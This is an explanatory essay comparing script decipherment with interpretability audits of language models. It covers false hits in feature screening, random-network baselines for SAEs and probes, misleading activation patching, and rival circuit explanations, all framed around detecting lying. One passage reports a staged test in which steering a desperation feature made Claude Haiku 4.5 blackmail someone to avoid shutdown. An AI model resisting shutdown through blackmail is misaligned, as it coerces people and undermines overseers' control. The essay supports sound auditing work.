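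In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for one other letter. English has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26, so the key entropy H(K) is 88.4 bits. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 because English is so predictable, so the redundancy D is 3.2 bits per letter. The unicity distance is 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters. With 10 letters of ciphertext, about 2^56 keys would still give readable English. With 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key would do so is about one in a trillion.

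More text is needed when a rule lets the reader choose between several values for a sign. If the rule allows two values but the reader must use the same one every time a given sign occurs, the key grows by at most 26 bits and the text needed rises to about 36 letters. The problem is much worse if the reader can choose again at each occurrence, because every new letter then adds freedom as well as evidence. With v permitted values, the choice adds log₂ v bits per letter, and the formula becomes U = H(K) ÷ (D − log₂ v).

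| Values the reader may choose from at each occurrence | Redundancy left, in bits per letter | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 40 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 55 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 74 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 442 |
| 10 | below zero | no length is enough |

This is the mathematical version of a common complaint about decipherments. The classicist Arthur Beattie, for example, argued that the spelling rules for Linear B were too loose.

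Newbold's rearranging belongs in the bottom row. A block of 55 letters with ordinary Latin letter frequencies has about 2^181 different arrangements. If Latin is about as redundant as English, its patterns supply only 55 × 3.2 = 176 bits to choose among them. Each new block added more arrangements than Latin's patterns could rule out, so a longer manuscript would not have helped. This calculation understates the problem, because it leaves out his other steps, and because rearranged Latin already has the letter frequencies of Latin and so makes sense more often than random letters would. Kircher's translations were even less constrained. Almost any string of pious ideas counted as a success, so D is close to zero.

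Even for English, the figure of 28 depends on assumptions. *Information Theory* (2005), a set of lecture notes, gets 22 letters by counting only the part of the key that a short message uses and setting D at 2.7. Counting the whole key with the same D would give 33. The approximation is also poor for very short texts. In *Theoretical Security*, Pommerening applies it to a cipher that shifts every letter by the same amount and gets 1.5 letters, although an earlier example had suggested about five.

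For an unknown language the formula is only a guide, because nobody can measure the redundancy of a language they can't read. Decipherers may not know how many signs the script has, or whether the signs stand for letters or syllables, so H(K) is uncertain too. They can also lower D without noticing, because each odd spelling, otherwise unknown word or broken rule of grammar they accept enlarges the set of texts that count as readable. They can still use the formula to compare two methods on the same text, since the method that permits more values per sign needs more text to support it.

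### Ten false features from ten thousand

An auditor can't compute a unicity distance for a feature's label, because nobody can list all the labels that would have counted as a success. It is easier to count the features a team tries. Suppose a team screens 10,000 SAE features for ones that are more active when a model lies, and its test wrongly flags an irrelevant feature 0.1% of the time. Even if no feature is related to lying, the team should expect 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 hits. If the errors are independent, the chance of no hits is about 1 in 22,000.

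These ten features will not look like errors, because each will have a statistically significant result, a set of passages on which it is active, and an automatic label. Someone who reads the passages with lying in mind will probably see a connection in a few of them.

The team should therefore compare its number of hits with ten. Twelve hits could easily be chance. Sixty would suggest that about fifty are real, though the team wouldn't know which. To limit false hits, it could apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false hit below 5% would require each feature to pass at a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or 5 in a million. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hits among those reported.

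The best-known demonstration of the problem comes from brain imaging. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Researchers divide such a scan into small blocks called voxels and test each for a change in signal during the task. With a threshold of 0.1% and no correction for the number of tests, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were significant, and several formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would give about eight on average. After correction, no voxels were significant, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the limit on errors to 25%.

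Bennett and colleagues later published the study as a journal article and checked how often imaging studies corrected for multiple tests. In five journals from 2008, between 60% and 75% of the relevant studies did. The salmon study showed only that researchers need to make this correction. *Go Figure*, an article on neuroscience images, calls it a misreading to cite the study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable, as people often do.

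Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the strict threshold used in correction can also discard real effects. In an audit, the discarded feature might be the one that drives deception. The paper also allows researchers to screen leniently and then use separate data to test whatever passes. In the example, each of the ten false hits would have a 0.1% chance of passing again, so the team should expect an average of 0.01 false hits to remain.

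Testing a reading on new prompts rules out chance matches but not confounds. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of sentences in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron active on all of them could stand for "doctor" or "male", and more sentences of the same kind would not show which. Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, which here means finding sentences on which the neuron would behave differently under the two readings.

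### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the fish, describes how a full analysis can produce an explanation for a system that contains no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. When this random network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% level. Those correlations are weak, and a correction for multiple tests would probably remove them. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with guessing but no larger than a random network produces.

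A random network makes a good null baseline for claims about what a model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues used one in 2018 to check saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Some kinds of map looked much the same after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. To test probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label. If a probe learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones, much of its accuracy on the real ones comes from its own capacity to learn labels rather than from what the model has learned.

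*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects reports of saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit searches producing plausible findings on random networks. It also includes such a report for causal abstraction, in which researchers match parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm and swap activations to test the match. So experiments that intervene on a network can mislead too. Activation patching can also create an illusion by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

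The result on SAEs comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the same model before any training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
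- the same, except that the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token on entry) stayed as trained
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word ever looked the same twice.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text for each version and drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each feature, then tried to use the label to distinguish passages with the right tokens marked from passages with the wrong tokens marked. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, and a perfect label scores 1.

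In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The SAEs also explained a broadly similar share of the variance in both versions. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks well.

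The three passages that most strongly activate one feature of a fully randomised model mention Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and the active token in each is "Stark". The automatic label, however, describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Like Kircher's translations of hieroglyphs, the label is a specific reading that the evidence does not support.

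The average scores did not show some real differences between the random networks and the trained models. Most features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still matched their labels well. Heap and colleagues measured this spread with entropy, which is zero when all of a feature's activity falls on one token and rises as the activity spreads across more tokens.

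Heap and colleagues first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to place more of the blame on the metrics. They say that SAEs may capture more from a trained model than from a random one. There is some evidence for this, at least outside language. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better when the network was trained. Heap and colleagues reply that board games are very different from text, where a useful concept is often tied to a rare word.

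A feature labelled "deception" would get a high score in either kind of network even if it only responded to the token "deceive". To show that it tracks anything more, an auditor needs to test it on passages that describe deception without the obvious words, and on others that use those words but don't describe deception.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the SAE instead and kept the language model as trained. Their closest match to an ordinary SAE started with random feature directions and could move each one only a limited way during training. On Gemma 2 2B it did nearly as well as a fully trained SAE:

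| Measure | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with a single feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the single-feature result partly to the size of the dictionary. For almost any concept, some of the tens of thousands of features will match by chance, much as in the screening example.

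The result is less damning than it looks, because the limit on how far the directions could move was fairly loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so turning 37 degrees towards something useful is a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell to about 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Those scores are surprisingly good for random directions, but an ordinary SAE scores clearly higher.

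They also tried four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some of which were active far more often than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, which Heap and colleagues had used, recovered 43%. For an auditor looking for a rarely active mechanism, these low recovery rates are more worrying than the comparison with random directions.

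### What a random network keeps of its input

A good objection to using networks with random weights in this way is that they still receive real text and pass along much of its structure. A finding in such a network may therefore be correct, in which case the same finding in a trained model is not spurious either.

The simplest case is a single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights, W. Suppose the input is a combination of a few features, h = Dz, with directions D and strengths z. The output is Wh = (WD)z. The layer changes the directions but not the strengths, only a few of which are above zero, so an SAE trained on the output could recover the same features. Real layers do more than this, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks seemed to preserve such structure and perhaps sharpen it. They leave open which effect explains their main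 result. If the SAE is recovering features of the input, the "Stark" feature is a real feature of the text and only its label is wrong.

The objection is correct about what the network contains, but it does not justify a claim that the model *learned* something or computes it. To support that claim, the team needs a comparison that keeps whatever the input already provides and removes only what the team wants to credit to the model. It can keep the trained embeddings, randomise the layers above them, and measure how much better the real model does than the partly randomised one.

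*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The team applies its method to the real model and to B randomised copies, and gives each a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05. With 100 copies it is about 0.01.

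The paper applies the comparison to three probes, each with 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random copies only on the middle layers. In both tests, the copies' embeddings were random as well as their layers. The other layers of the trained model also hold information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the words and survives a pass through random layers.

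The third experiment, which kept the trained embeddings, answers the objection most clearly. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the model the gap was far larger than chance would explain. So the trained layers add something to the model's representation of geography, but anyone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited them with much that was already in the embeddings.

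Different baselines answer different questions, and a report needs to say which one it used.

| What the team randomises | What the real result shows if it is clearly better |
|---|---|
| The labels on the examples | The method found more than chance patterns |
| All the model's weights | Training contributed something, though perhaps only in the embeddings |
| The layers, but not the embeddings | The layers add something to what the embeddings provide |
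| The feature directions of the SAE | Learning those directions helped |

How the weights are randomised also matters. Heap and colleagues found that models given random weights of the same size as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the original untrained model did. A team that used only the untrained model would therefore have had an easier baseline to beat.

Suppose an auditing team has a probe for lying that scores 0.93, where guessing scores 0.5. If the same probe scores 0.90 on copies of the model with randomised layers, most of its success comes from the wording of the prompts, and the trained layers add only 0.03. The probe might still be useful for flagging lies on similar prompts, but it would be poor evidence that the model represents its own dishonesty.

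*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random baselines as part of a broader proposal to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured the fit. They would also report how much the explanation changes with the random seed, the data and their analysis choices, and test it against named alternatives. Exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, would be exempt. The paper points out that many improvements to methods so far, such as limits on how much a probe can learn, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time, which weakens the objection that the field just needs better methods.

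These checks take little compute, since nobody has to retrain the model, and some baselines need only one extra pass through it. But the test against random networks is, in the paper's words, "a low bar". It shows that a random network would not have given the same finding, yet two incompatible explanations of a trained model can both pass it easily.

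## Checking that the model uses what was read, and that no rival account fits

Researchers can test whether a model uses a component by altering its activations and checking how the output changes, an experiment that decipherers could not run on an inscription. But the alteration can change the output for a reason other than the one being tested, and even when it works as intended, several incompatible explanations may predict the same result.

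### Ablation, steering and patching

Many later tests build on the GPT-2 circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the two names, detects which one occurs twice and predicts the other. They sorted the circuit's attention heads into seven groups by the job each seemed to do. One group, the S-Inhibition heads, mostly sends a signal about position, which in this example marks the second name as the one to ignore. Another group, the name movers, uses this signal to copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

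The simplest test of such a claim is ablation. The researcher switches off a component by setting its output to zero or to an average value, then runs the model again. If the name movers supply the name, the model should assign "Mary" a lower probability without them.

In steering, the researcher picks a direction v, such as one that seems to represent refusal, and replaces the activations h with h + αv. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative α should weaken it.

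Activation patching replaces a component's activations on one input with its activations on another. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activations, then inserts them at the same component while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

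For the name task, the second input is the same sentence with Mary and John in the opposite order at the start. Its position signal is "ignore the name that came first". Patching that signal into the run on the original sentence should make the model ignore Mary and wrongly predict "John". GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and the drop in that ratio shows how much of the signal the patch carried.

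Interventions can separate features that otherwise look the same. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model was asked the colour of grass. Both had example passages about green and pushed the model towards green-related words, so an automatic labeller could reasonably have called both "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting the other had no effect on that question but changed the answer to a question about the hexadecimal code for green.

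The same researchers tested several features related to desperation in a staged scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. When the researchers strengthened one feature, the model resorted to blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect. They suspect the others relate to discussing desperation rather than acting on it.

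They also asked another model, Opus 4.7, to predict which feature in a group of look-alikes would change the behaviour. They scored its rankings from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. It scored 0.457 when shown each feature's example passages, and improved to 0.355 when given details of the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. Anthropic calls these results preliminary, and they cover only ten groups, but they suggest that researchers can't yet skip the intervention.

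### A patch that works through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues use a network small enough to work through by hand to show how patching can mislead. The network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x). Its output is 2·h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on the first value. Changing the second would change the output, but it is always zero, so only the third carries x from input to output.

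Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 7 into an input of 3, along some direction v of length 1. The patch changes the activations only along v:

patched h = h(3) + [v·h(7) − v·h(3)] v

For the direction that combines the first two units equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the bracket is 7/√2 − 3/√2 = 4/√2. Multiplying by v gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched activations are (5, 2, 3) and the output is 2×2 + 3 = 7.

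| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (7, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Second unit | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Third unit | (3, 0, 7) | 7 |
| First and second combined | (5, 2, 3) | 7 |

The combined patch works as well as the patch on the third unit, for any pair of numbers. A researcher who tried only the combined patch would conclude that the first two units carry the number. But the patch has created a pathway that the network doesn't use. The first unit differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the second unit, which can affect the output.

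Real models have many disconnected directions. Each layer of GPT-2 contains a block of neurons, called an MLP, that computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the larger space have no effect on anything later. An automatic search for a direction that changes the output can combine one of these disconnected directions with a dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues ran such a search in an MLP that lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution. Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But replacing all the MLP's activations slightly increased the preference. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%, which suggests that most of the effect was an illusion.

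They ran the same search on the running total that passes between layers. The direction they found there cut the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. After they removed the disconnected part, the cut was still 127.5%. Patching the whole component and removing the disconnected part require no new theory of the model, and an auditor can ask whether a team ran both checks.

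In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, dispute that these cases are illusions. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under the definition, and they attribute the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the small network, where a different choice of axes would make the combined direction look like the real one and the third unit look anomalous. They reply that in GPT-2 such a change would have to mix activations from different components. The dispute is partly about what should count as a component, but both sides agree that a change in the output does not settle it.

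### When other components take over

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because other components can take over its role, as the backups for GPT-2's name movers do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation when models recall facts. This is surprising because nobody ablates a model in ordinary use, so the ability to recover seems to waste parameters.

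Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the score for the right answer. When a researcher removes it, other heads add 1.6 more than before, so the score falls by only 0.4. A researcher who looks only at this fall will underestimate the head's normal contribution by a factor of five, and may leave the head out of the circuit if they rank components this way.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the compensation by comparing what each head normally contributes with how far the score falls without it. In Pythia-1B, across a million tokens, many heads in the later layers had partial backups, and the effect also appeared in models of other sizes and families. Removing a head usually still lowered the score slightly but noticeably. Auditors can therefore hope to detect a component that has backups, but a small effect doesn't prove that the component does little.

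Ablation can also err in the other direction, by making a component look more necessary than it is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare ablation with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after researchers permanently destroy the same region. The sudden change seems to disturb other regions that could function without the silenced one. A network's output after an ablation likewise depends on both the missing component and how the other components respond to its absence.

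### Rival languages for Linear A

A team that avoids all these traps and establishes that a component affects the output still has to say what the component does, and more than one description may fit. Scholars of Linear A have faced an extreme version of this problem, with several incompatible languages proposed for the same short texts. The review *La decifrazione della Lineare A* (Bryn Mawr Classical Review, 2019) mentions Greek, Etruscan and Akkadian, which belong to three language families.

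The book under review claimed that the language of Linear A was Greek "beyond any denial". It interpreted *ta-sa-za* as *thalassa*, the Greek for "sea", by taking the second sign as *la* and the third as *sa*, without explaining either change. It also read one sign as *ze* on one inscription and as *ta* on another. If a sign can be given a new value each time it occurs, supporting a reading takes far more text than Linear A provides. The reviewer contrasts this with slower work on names of people and places that occur in both Linear A and Linear B. Those names support shared sounds for at least 16 signs, and comparing variant spellings and endings has added another 14.

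The latest proposal came in June 2026 from Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), by a writer who knows Di Mino socially, reports that he began with a prayer formula found at five sanctuary sites. Its first word contains sign 301, whose sound is unknown. Di Mino gave it the value *na* because the word would then contain the consonants of the Semitic root N-W-Y, meaning "to dwell". He then proposed values for 40 signs, 13 of them previously unread, and translations for 408 words. He claims the language was a Semitic forerunner of Hebrew.

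Di Mino used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write scripts that searched and cross-referenced the inscriptions. According to an article reprinted by Stuff, the central idea was his own and the AI helped him organise the texts. He sets out his argument mainly in a nine-page draft, *Ya Diktu: Grammar of the Minoan Peak Sanctuary Libation Formula*. In June, AI Clambake reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his claims. As of early December 2026, no specialist appears to have published a verdict.

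Caution is warranted in the meantime because the value *na* rests on the expectation that the word meant "to dwell". Champollion's *m* first rested on a similar expectation, that a name was Ramses, but he could check the value in other words because he knew Coptic. The prayer formula also contains a different sign that scholars read as *na*, so Di Mino needs two signs for the same or nearly the same syllable. Linear B has a few such pairs, so this doesn't rule out the value, but the second sign needs an explanation.

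Semitic roots also make chance matches easy, because most have three consonants and the reader can largely ignore the vowels. Linear B signs distinguish 12 consonants, which gives 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations of three. If a dictionary lists 2,000 roots and they are spread across these combinations at random, about two-thirds of the combinations will match at least one root. Searching several Semitic languages raises that share. The meaning must also suit the inscription, but many verbs could appear in a prayer. A long list of translated words is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

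A Semitic reading is still a serious possibility. In the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Is Linear A Semitic?*, a former student of Cyrus Gordon complains that scholars dismissed his reading partly out of a prejudice that Semitic peoples did not go to sea. That would be a bad reason to reject it, but Elizabeth Barber argues in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* that the surviving inscriptions are too short to prove a decipherment, even if the language was Semitic. None of these proposals affects the reading of *ku-ro* as "total".

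### Several correct circuits in one network

Researchers can collect much more data from a network than scholars have for Linear A, so we might reasonably expect only one explanation to fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They borrowed the idea of identification from statistics, where it means that the evidence singles out one explanation.

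One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1. It could also check for the first input without the second, then for the second without the first, and accept either. Both methods always give the same answer, but through different steps.

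Méloux and colleagues found many circuits within this network that reproduced its outputs perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of any given circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched each algorithm's steps. They tested these matches by changing activations and comparing the results with what each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed with a perfect score, each in more than one place, so interventions were not enough to choose between them.

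Two circuits can tie for the smallest that works, so the common response of preferring the smallest doesn't always pick one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple case. Suppose a model outputs yes if either A or B is true, and both are true on every test prompt. The pathway for A and the pathway for B are each enough to produce the answer, and they are equally small.

These are toy cases, and larger models might not have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that, by counting circuits much as Shannon counted keys. A model with 40 components has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, subsets of components, each a possible circuit. If the combined outputs of these subsets fell into a million distinguishable values, an average of about a million subsets would share each value. Many different subsets must therefore give nearly the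 same result, and if the model favours its answer by a wide enough margin, they will all give that answer. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, some of these circuits have little overlap.

Experiments on language models also find alternatives, but their results differ on how much these matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers varied the input text but kept the task the same, their method found interchangeable circuits made of different components. Such variation would be fairly harmless, because a report could describe the shared mechanism without tying it to particular components. Hu and colleagues likewise cite evidence that a model's overall algorithm can stay much the same while the components that carry it out change.

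*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a researcher could reasonably make either way in a circuit analysis, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Two competent teams could therefore give a regulator different explanations of the same model, each supported by evidence.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) may explain part of the variation. It tested every subset of each group of neurons that a researcher would normally report for a model's answer to a question, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A team could therefore report the model's confidence on each prompt and look harder for alternative circuits where confidence was low.

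### SAE features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a version of the same problem, because the features they find depend on how many the researcher asks for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 SAEs whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. If reconstruction of the activations improved, the new feature held information the smaller SAE had lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information in some other form.

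*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) summarises a finding that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one. A small SAE can therefore lack the feature an auditor wants. But a larger SAE may replace the smaller one's features rather than only adding to them. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might instead learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", because then only one feature needs to be active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

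Leask and colleagues found many such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A feature labelled "deception" might similarly combine fiction, secrecy and crime in one SAE and be split up in another. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For an audit, a finding that appears at several sizes deserves more trust than one that depends on a single SAE.

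### Three accounts of networks that learned the same task

Researchers can also disagree for years about a network that does something simple and exactly defined. One such task is group composition. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Given two shuffles, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. It has only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all.

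*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for shuffles a and b to get the matrix for the combined shuffle, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It then compares the product with the matrix of every candidate answer c, scoring each by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(abc⁻¹). That sum is largest when c = ab, because ρ(abc⁻¹) is then the matrix for leaving the cards alone. The researchers had good evidence for this account, since they found the matrices for a and b in the first part of the network and the matrix for ab in later activations.

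Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gave a different account of networks trained on shuffles of five and six items, in which the networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every shuffle that moves the top card to third place. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to fifth, the two together move the top card to fifth. The network can work out the whole answer by combining enough such facts, without multiplying matrices.

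Both accounts could look right because any pattern over the elements of a finite group, including membership of a coset, can be written in terms of entries from such matrices. A network that used cosets would therefore contain activations that matched matrix entries. The coset paper concludes that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data" and that a proposed mechanism remains a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly.

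*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025) then reported structure that both earlier accounts had missed, and partly reconciled the two. It tested its explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. The proven minimum was at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained on five-item shuffles, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful minimum. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) returns to matrices in a theoretical analysis of how such networks train. If one small network with a known task can support three accounts in a row, a first account of deception in a large model should be treated as tentative.

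### The audit by Lin and Liu

A causal claim about a circuit depends on assumptions that the usual scores do not test. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: that the circuit includes every pathway that matters, that patching does not activate a dormant one, and that the measured score reflects the behaviour of interest. A circuit can score high on faithfulness or completeness even when any of these assumptions fails, so Lin and Liu argue that validating a circuit is not the same as identifying it.

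In May 2026 Lin and Liu published an audit of how often papers state such assumptions. One coder first searched the main text of ten deliberately chosen papers. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight relied at least partly on a test score to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Two people then independently coded 30 papers, and again none had a dedicated section.

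The figure of 0 out of 30 is weaker than it looks, because the coders saw only the title, the abstract and basic details such as the year, and an abstract rarely lists a paper's sections. The search of ten full papers is better evidence, but the sample is small and one person did the coding. Neither audit is enough to estimate how common the omission is across the field.

The two coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. It was 0.43 on whether papers used test scores in place of assumptions, and the number judged to do so ranged from 19 to 26 depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. They may be right, but short abstracts or vague coding rules would also lower agreement.

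They also fault Wang and colleagues for never engaging with the problem of dormant pathways, which is a little unfair because Makelov and colleagues described that problem a year after Wang's paper. Still, the general complaint has some independent support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

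Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from economics, where researchers normally state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. They say a paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and what strategy supports it. The paper should number its assumptions and defend each one with a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of the finding that would count against it. It should also explain how its conclusions would change if a key assumption failed. They admit that researchers could meet these requirements with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers watch for it.

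The norm would also suit an audit report. Suppose a team writes that suppressing one direction halves the rate at which a model lies. Under the norm, the team would add that this claim assumes the change does not work through a dormant pathway, and that the effect was nearly as large after they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They would also say whether they had looked for backups. If they had not, they could still claim some control over lying on the tested prompts, but not that they had found the mechanism for lying.

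### When a useful intervention is enough

A developer might reply that an explanation need not be unique if the intervention works. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might only need to predict a model's behaviour or allow someone to control it. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Nanda and colleagues (2025), who would judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. Researchers have had some practical successes, such as steering models to refuse requests and teaching chess grandmasters new concepts drawn from a network.

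Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one set of prompts may not carry over to others. Researchers have found that some edits to a model's facts failed when they rephrased the question, and that some probes failed on new kinds of text. Ruling out rival explanations gives developers some idea of when an intervention will stop working, which they might otherwise learn only after release.

How much this matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only a representation that keeps the two classes separable, and that steering needs the right group of directions but not each direction individually. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual parts. So a monitor that flags lies could be useful even if several rival accounts explain why it works, provided developers keep checking it on the kind of text it will be used on. Removing a behaviour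 is more demanding, because the behaviour could return through any pathway left in place.

An auditor can make the problem manageable by asking the team to name the rival accounts it considers plausible and a case where their predictions differ. For a feature that might track only instructions to deceive, such a case would be a lie the model wasn't instructed to tell. Some rival accounts, such as the two ways to compute "exclusive or", predict the same output for every input, but the difference between them could matter a lot to someone about to edit the network.

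## Testing a reading on material it was not built from

A reading can beat its known rivals and still fit only the texts or prompts it was built from. A held-out test checks for this with material that was not used to build the reading. Decipherers can rarely run one because new inscriptions turn up slowly. Linear B was a lucky exception. A new tablet became legible less than a year after the decipherment and convinced several leading doubters.

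### From word endings to a grid

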